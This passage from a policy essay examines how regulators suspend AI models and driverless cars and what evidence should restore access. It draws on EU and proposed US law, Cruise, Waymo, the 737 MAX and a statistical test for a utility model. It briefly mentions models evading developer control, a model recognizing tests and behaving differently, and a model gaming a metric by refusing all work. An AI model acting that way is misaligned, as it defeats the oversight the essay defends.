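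2. If the company doesn't act, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the software in France and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
3. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the Act treats the ban as justified and the other countries must follow it.
4. If someone objects, the Commission consults the authority and the companies. It decides within six months of the notification whether France was right. If it wasn't, France must lift the ban.

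For practices that the Act prohibits, the last two periods shrink to 30 and 60 days. If a vendor has wrongly classified its system as low-risk, Article 80 lets the authority require the vendor to meet the stricter rules.

The recruitment firm, as a deployer, has more of a role here than in a case about a model. The Act counts deployers among the "operators" an authority can give orders to. If the French authority orders the firm itself to stop, the authority must give it reasons and normally 10 working days to respond, and the firm can challenge the order in a French court. If the order goes only to the vendor, the firm has no clear right to a hearing. It can still send the authority its records, and the Commission might consult it in a dispute between countries.

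A deployer that has reason to think its use of a high-risk system presents a risk must also suspend that use and tell the vendor and the authority, without waiting for an order. It can do this faster than any official can issue one, but it bears the cost of switching.

### The FRONTIER Act

None of the American proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Trahan has since revised it.

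The July version would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two stages. The secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time for that. A final order would require a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding.

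Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. A district judge can hear witnesses and settle disputed facts, an advantage Anthropic lacked when it had to take its § 4713 case straight to an appeals court. The summary mentions no hearing for deployers.

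A finding of imminent catastrophic risk would be hard to make. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a weapon, from certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. It must also arise from a single incident, so a model that stole $2 billion through thousands of unrelated thefts might fall outside the definition. An earlier draft had no single-incident requirement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. "Imminent" means "present or impending", so it is unclear whether a danger six weeks away would count.

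The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage a repeat of the June export control letter. But an official could avoid the limit by citing another reason, such as use by a foreign military, and the Pentagon could still exclude a vendor as a supply-chain risk.

### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft

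Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In September, he had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

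If a vendor needed government approval for its model, that approval would count as a federal license. Unless Congress wrote an exemption, § 558(c) would normally entitle the vendor to notice and a chance to comply before the government withdrew the approval. A vendor still waiting for its first approval would have much less protection, for the same reason that Roth had none, and could also lose months to delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that an earlier proposal for checks before release would be binding only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up.

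The SAFE AI Act would give the government emergency authority over models that pose what Representative Sara Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger". On November 19, she, Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Don Beyer published an outline that included "due process" and civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They released a discussion draft on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer.

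The SAFE AI Act's standard of "serious and immediate danger" could cover much smaller harms than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. This makes it more useful against, for example, a model that is helping thieves empty bank accounts, but it also gives more discretion to whoever holds the power.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would require the government to persuade a court before it blocks a model, The Next Web reported. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment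 to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics accused Anthropic of letting tech firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. The July FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures, so the complaint applies to both. The two proposals differ more in who decides and when. Anthropic lost customers because of two sudden government orders in 2026 and has an obvious interest in making a third one harder. That is a reason to examine its proposal closely, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

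### What the three states can do

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models should be required to publish safety frameworks, which are their plans for managing severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish these frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

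None of the three appears to let a state official withdraw a model. California's SB 53 requires developers to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't give the authorities power to switch the model off. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In November 2026 his administration published recommendations for stronger rules. California's proposals now include emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

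SB 53 affects withdrawals indirectly. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises to withdraw a model under certain conditions, the state can penalize the developer for leaving it running when those conditions are met.

California's attorney general must file a civil lawsuit to impose a penalty, so the developer can contest the evidence before a judge and appeal before it pays. New York also relies on its attorney general to sue, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and Illinois appears to use the same process. In the EU, the Commission sets the fine first, and the company then has to sue to challenge it.

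The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as the Foundation for American Innovation explained. Transformer reports that the revised version, like the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Law or proposal | Who may block a model | On what finding | When the vendor is heard | Court |
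|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | 10 working days or more beforehand; afterward if urgent | General Court, afterward |
| EU, AI systems | A national authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the Act | The same | National courts, afterward |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The secretary of commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Notice first unless too urgent; expedited hearing on request | Federal district court in Washington, afterward |
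| MONITOR Act | The federal government | The model lacks the required approval | When it seeks approval | Ordinary federal review, unless the bill changes it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The federal government | Serious and immediate danger | The sponsors promise "due process" | Ordinary federal review, unless the bill changes it |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | In court | A court must agree first |
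| California, New York and Illinois | Apparently nobody | None | In a lawsuit over a penalty | State courts, before any penalty |

### Should the order or the judge come first?

The United States already uses both designs to protect workers. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine can order everyone out at once, and the operator can challenge the order afterward. In a factory, an Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspector can only urge the employer to act. If the employer refuses, the government has to ask a federal judge for an order.

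Supporters of letting an agency act first can point to speed and expertise. A working jailbreak can spread in hours, and an agency with its own evaluators can check a report faster than a judge who has never tested a model. The evidence may also be classified. A judge who hears only the government's side, as often happens in an emergency, may approve nearly everything, which would add delay but little protection.

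Courts can act quickly, however. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks, even before hearing the other side, if sworn evidence shows an immediate and irreparable injury. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, with one extension allowed. In June, nearly a day passed between Amazon's call and the Commerce Department's letter. That was probably long enough to reach a judge, who could have required the government to put its evidence in writing.

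A more important advantage of making the agency go to court first is that a court reviews every case. When the agency can issue the order first, a court reviews it only if someone sues, and the vendor may prefer to negotiate with a regulator it will need again. In June, Anthropic negotiated, and one of its customers filed the lawsuit.

Whether an agency needs a judge's approval to stop a model should depend mainly on how long the order lasts. An agency should be able to stop a model for a few days by itself, because a mistaken stop that short does limited harm, while waiting for a judge might do more. After two weeks, the case for acting alone is much weaker, because the government has had time to assemble its evidence and the vendor has had time to answer it. The July FRONTIER Act would let the secretary keep a model off the market for 135 days, through one provisional and one final order,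 before having to make a new finding. No judge would have to approve unless the developer sued. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end well within the first 45 days.

Requiring a judge to confirm any order that lasts longer than 14 days would fix this with little burden. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so courts would probably see only a few such cases a year. The judge would need technical help. Federal courts can appoint their own expert, who would need the kind of model access that the EU's evaluators have.

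## What should a model have to show to regain access?

A contractor's employee who loses a clearance can apply again a year after the initial decision. The employer has to sponsor the application, and the applicant must give the director of DOHA a copy of the old decision, with evidence that they have fixed the problem or made it much less serious. If the director refuses to reopen the case, the applicant has to wait another year.

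Much of the evidence that helps people concerns time, changed circumstances, treatment or candor. Only some of it means anything for a model:

| What helps a person | Example | Does it help a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No drug use for several years | No, because a fixed version will fail the same way a year later |
| Changed circumstances | The divorce that caused the debts is over | Yes, if the deployer has removed the tool or data that led to the failure |
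| Treatment | An alcohol program, followed by abstinence | Retraining is similar, but it creates a new version that may have new faults |
| Candor | Correcting a false answer before anyone asks | Only as evidence about the vendor |

Under the alcohol guideline, a person who has finished a treatment program must also show a clear pattern of drinking less or not at all. Likewise, a vendor should have to show how its retrained model behaves, not just that it was retrained.

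SEAD 4 also allows conditional clearances. An agency can grant or continue a clearance when the person has only partly resolved the concern, if extra security measures cover the rest. These may include monitoring, restricted access, counseling or regular financial statements. The engineer with credit card debt might keep her clearance if she sends proof of her repayments every three months. Conditional access suits models even better, because a deployer can log every action.

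### Cruise: a fix was not enough

California requires permits for driverless cars, so it has had to decide what an AI system must show to regain access. On October 2, 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

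Cruise met officials from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention the later movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning.

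The DMV found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff had tried to play the whole video, that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. It found no intent to deceive. On either account, officials left the meeting without learning about the dragging, which Cruise knew about and they needed to know.

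To end the suspension, Cruise had to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) added that the suspension had "no set time" and that the department had given Cruise the steps for reinstatement. Neither document set a test that the cars had to pass. During the suspension, Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver.

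Cruise changed the software within weeks and recalled 950 cars to install the update, but its credibility took longer to repair. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives. In 2024 Cruise admitted sending a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. By that fall it was driving in California again with people at the wheel, but GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

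A software update could address the finding that the cars were unsafe, but not the finding that Cruise had misled officials. An order based on both findings should set a separate condition for each. A vendor's dishonesty also makes safety harder to judge, because a regulator that relies on the vendor's own data has little usable evidence once it stops trusting the vendor.

### Waymo: a fix that did not last

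On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It was the second time that year Waymo had left those freeways. In May it paused freeway rides in four areas after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled thousands of vehicles over the problem, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the rides' return on July 29. Waymo said it had updated the software.

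The failures continued, with eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, but the DMV found an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Its spokesman told KQED that the incidents came after corrective actions for the May failures (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

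The order is much narrower than the one against Cruise. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. It also still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority.

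To return to California freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will review the evidence and decide, but it has not said how many miles or tests would be enough. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline.

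Waymo filed two federal recalls on November 19, apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on November 6. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for that problem and keeping its cars off freeways. No report of their return to freeways had appeared by early December.

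Federal investigators are also examining an earlier Waymo fix. The company updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A vendor may sincerely believe it has fixed a fault and be wrong, so its announcement shouldn't be enough to restore access.

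Returning to a small part of the freeway network might not have revealed the problem either. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every four or five days across all of Waymo's freeway driving. If the company had restored only 5% of that driving, it could have expected about one incident every three months. A first month without incidents would have been likely even if the software was no better. Waymo would learn more by sending cars past closed lanes on purpose, with a specialist ready to take over.

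### California's current rules

The California DMV finalized new rules for driverless cars on April 28, 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* normally requires the department to give 30 days' written notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts a permit. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days can have one before the order takes effect.

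The DMV can act immediately in cases such as an imminent hazard, a misrepresentation about safety, or an open federal recall of the driving system. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The order stays in force in the meantime. At a hearing on an immediate suspension, the company must show why the suspension should not continue. The department's director or one of its employees decides. The rules do not specify who has to prove what when the order is only a restriction, like Waymo's.

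The open-recall provision appears to let the DMV suspend all of Waymo's cars, including those on surface streets, but the DMV has not done so. Officials can more easily protect construction workers without stopping half a million trips a week because they can restrict just one type of road.

A company under a restriction can submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem, and once the DMV is satisfied, it "shall lift" the order. Lifting the order is then mandatory, but the provision sets no standard for satisfying the department and no deadline for its answer. By contrast, a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must usually test for at least 25,000 miles first. A similar minimum would make sense for a company returning to a road where its cars have failed.

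### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a fuller example of published criteria for a return to service. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. In August 2020 it published a summary of its review and a list of proposed changes, and gave the public 45 days to comment. It lifted the grounding that November, after 20 months.

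| Step | What happened with the 737 MAX | A comparable step for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Investigators found that flight-control software called MCAS could act on one faulty sensor and push the nose down repeatedly | Replay the failure and change one condition at a time |
| Change the design | Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors, activate only once per event and push less strongly than a pilot can pull | Retrain the model or change its tools and permissions |
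| Test independently | FAA pilots flew the aircraft, and a board that included NASA and Air Force experts reviewed the changes | Have an outside evaluator test the model on new cases |
| Train users | Pilots had to complete new simulator training | Teach staff which outputs to check |
| Return in stages | Airlines had to modify each aircraft and fly it without passengers first | Begin with limited permissions |

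Regulators elsewhere made their own decisions. The EU's aviation regulator cleared the aircraft in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Airlines and passengers could compare the regulators' reasons because much of the technical case was public. An agency could publish the same kind of information about a model without releasing its weights or the test questions.

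Finding the cause is the step that transfers least well to AI models. Engineers could trace the crashes to a sensor and to software that someone had written line by line. A vendor may be able to stop a model from failing without knowing which part of its training caused the failure. Agencies that insist on a full explanation might keep a sound model out indefinitely. They should accept strong test results instead, but require a larger and more varied test when nobody can explain the fault.

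Return criteria also cover only the problems someone thought to include. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. The missing bolts had nothing to do with MCAS, and the 2020 criteria would not have caught them. Similarly, a model reinstated because it stopped leaking files may still make arithmetic errors.

### Is the new version the same model?

A retrained model has different weights from the one that lost its authorization, whereas a repaired 737 MAX was still recognizably the same aircraft. The vendor can therefore argue that no agency has ever found a fault in the new model and that the agency should have to prove one. But if that argument always worked, a vendor could escape any revocation by making a trivial change and releasing the model under a new version number.

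The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a vendor develops from one large pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training) as part of the same model. That is a sensible way to stop vendors from avoiding their continuing duties under the AI Act, but it is too crude for reinstatement, because later training can remove a fault or introduce one.

Agencies should instead ask whether whatever caused the failure could have carried over:

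| What the vendor or deployer wants to bring back | Effect of the old finding |
|---|---|
| The same version, after a reviewer finds that the evidence was wrong | None, and access should return at once |
| The same version in a changed system | It still applies until tests show that the change prevents the failure |
| A new version built from the old weights | The agency presumes that the fault remains until tests show otherwise |
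| A version trained separately | The vendor starts afresh, but the agency tests for the old fault |

Mythos 5 partially returned first. Fable 5 then came back with a new classifier to block the reported jailbreak, so it belongs in the second row. The last row needs an exception for cases where the vendor reused the data or training method that probably caused the fault. In those cases, the presumption in the third row should apply. An agency can't tell this from the model's name, so the vendor should have to declare what it reused.

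If a vendor asks to skip some tests because the previous version passed them, the agency should also be able to consider that version's failures, since the vendor is asking it to treat the two versions as related. Boeing had a similar advantage when it certified the MAX as a variation on a design from the 1960s. Vendors may object that this punishes them for building on earlier work, as nearly all of them do, but they also benefit from the connection when it lets them skip tests.

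A finding that the vendor hid evidence concerns the company, so replacing the model's weights doesn't resolve it. The finding should continue to apply until the vendor has changed its reporting practices and an outsider has checked them, but it shouldn't count as proof that a new version has a technical fault.

### A worked test

Suppose a city water utility used a model to process 50 shutoff requests a day, mostly from people moving out. In testing, the model chose the wrong address in 2 of 1,000 runs, so the utility revoked its access. The vendor has retrained the model from the old weights and wants the model's access restored.

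The utility decides it can accept a failure rate below 0.2%, which would mean fewer than one wrong shutoff every ten days. By the 3/n rule, the new version needs about 1,500 runs without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Each run should test a different case.

Passing this test is harder than it may seem:

| True failure rate of the new version | Chance of 1,500 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% |
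| 0.1% | 22% |
| 0.05% | 47% |
| 0.02% | 74% |

A version that fails at half the permitted rate will still be rejected 78% of the time. The utility could let a version with one failure continue to a total of about 2,400 runs, and accept it if it doesn't fail again. It has to set this rule before testing starts, and account for the extra chance the rule gives a bad version of passing.

Repeated attempts are a bigger danger. A version with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The vendor should therefore have to report every attempt and make a real change to the model or its system before trying again.

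Someone other than the vendor should write the test cases and keep them private. The evaluator could base them on real requests and include many difficult ones, such as requests involving two apartments with nearly the same number. The evaluator should also test the old version. If it too gets all 1,500 cases right, the cases probably don't include whatever caused the original failures, and the new version's perfect score is little evidence that the fix worked. After the test, the evaluator can show the vendor the cases the model failed, but should replace them before any retest.

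The utility must also check that the model still does its job, because a version that refuses every shutoff would never choose a wrong address. If the new version refers half of all requests to a clerk when the old one referred a tenth, the utility may reasonably decide it isn't worth reinstating.

The model next moves to real work. Waymo's figures show that starting with very little of it means fewer failures occur, so staff learn less. The utility can avoid this by giving the model all the requests but not the power to act on them.

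| Stage | What the model may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Before return | Work only on test cases | 1,500 unseen cases with no wrong address |
| Days 1–30 | Propose every shutoff, for a clerk to approve | About 1,500 proposals with no wrong address |
| Days 31–90 | Shut off water by itself in one district | No wrong shutoff caused by the model |
| Day 90 | Continue in that district while the utility reviews the results | The remaining limits end unless the utility renews them in writing, with reasons |

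If the first two stages produce no failures, the utility has 3,000 clean cases. That puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.1%, provided the test cases were at least as hard as real ones. Clerks may stop reading carefully after hundreds of correct proposals, so a supervisor should occasionally insert a wrong address to see whether they catch it.

The review date keeps the trial from running indefinitely. Any update during the 90 days should go through the unseen test before it replaces the approved version, since otherwise the utility would be collecting evidence about a model it no longer runs.

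### Fixed criteria or discretion?

Publishing the number of clean runs required for reinstatement lets a vendor plan for them and prevents an official who dislikes the vendor from quietly raising the requirement, say from 1,500 to 15,000. It also lets deployers estimate when they will get their tool back. The public orders concerning Cruise and Waymo contained no such numbers.

Fixed tests can be gamed, however. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Independent testing can also be compromised. In December 2020, a Senate committee reported that during testing of the 737 MAX, Boeing staff had coached FAA test pilots before a simulator exercise that measured their reactions. A model might recognize a test without anyone having programmed it to. Private test cases and supervised real work make cheating harder, but a rule written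 after one failure may still miss a different kind of failure. Waymo's June recall concerned construction zones, but by November one of its cars had also tried to get around the police.

Discretion lets an official respond to such surprises. The DMV can ask Waymo about emergency vehicles as well as construction zones without first rewriting its regulations. But the official can also ask for things unrelated to the failure. Anthropic's commitments before Fable 5 returned, for example, went well beyond fixing one jailbreak.

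The best compromise is fixed criteria for the model's conduct and more discretion for the vendor's. Officials can measure how often a model picks the wrong address, but they have to use judgment to assess a company's honesty, and the "present responsibility" test for contractors already gives them a way to do that. If they add a technical requirement after publishing the criteria, they should have to explain in writing what new evidence justifies it. They should also have a deadline, such as 30 days, for answering a complete application, and the applicant should be able to appeal if officials miss it.

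This works less well for rare disasters. A utility can run 1,500 shutoff cases in a day, but no practical number of clean runs could show that a model will never help someone attack a power grid. In such cases, officials have to rely more on judgment and on restrictions that would limit the damage if the model failed again.
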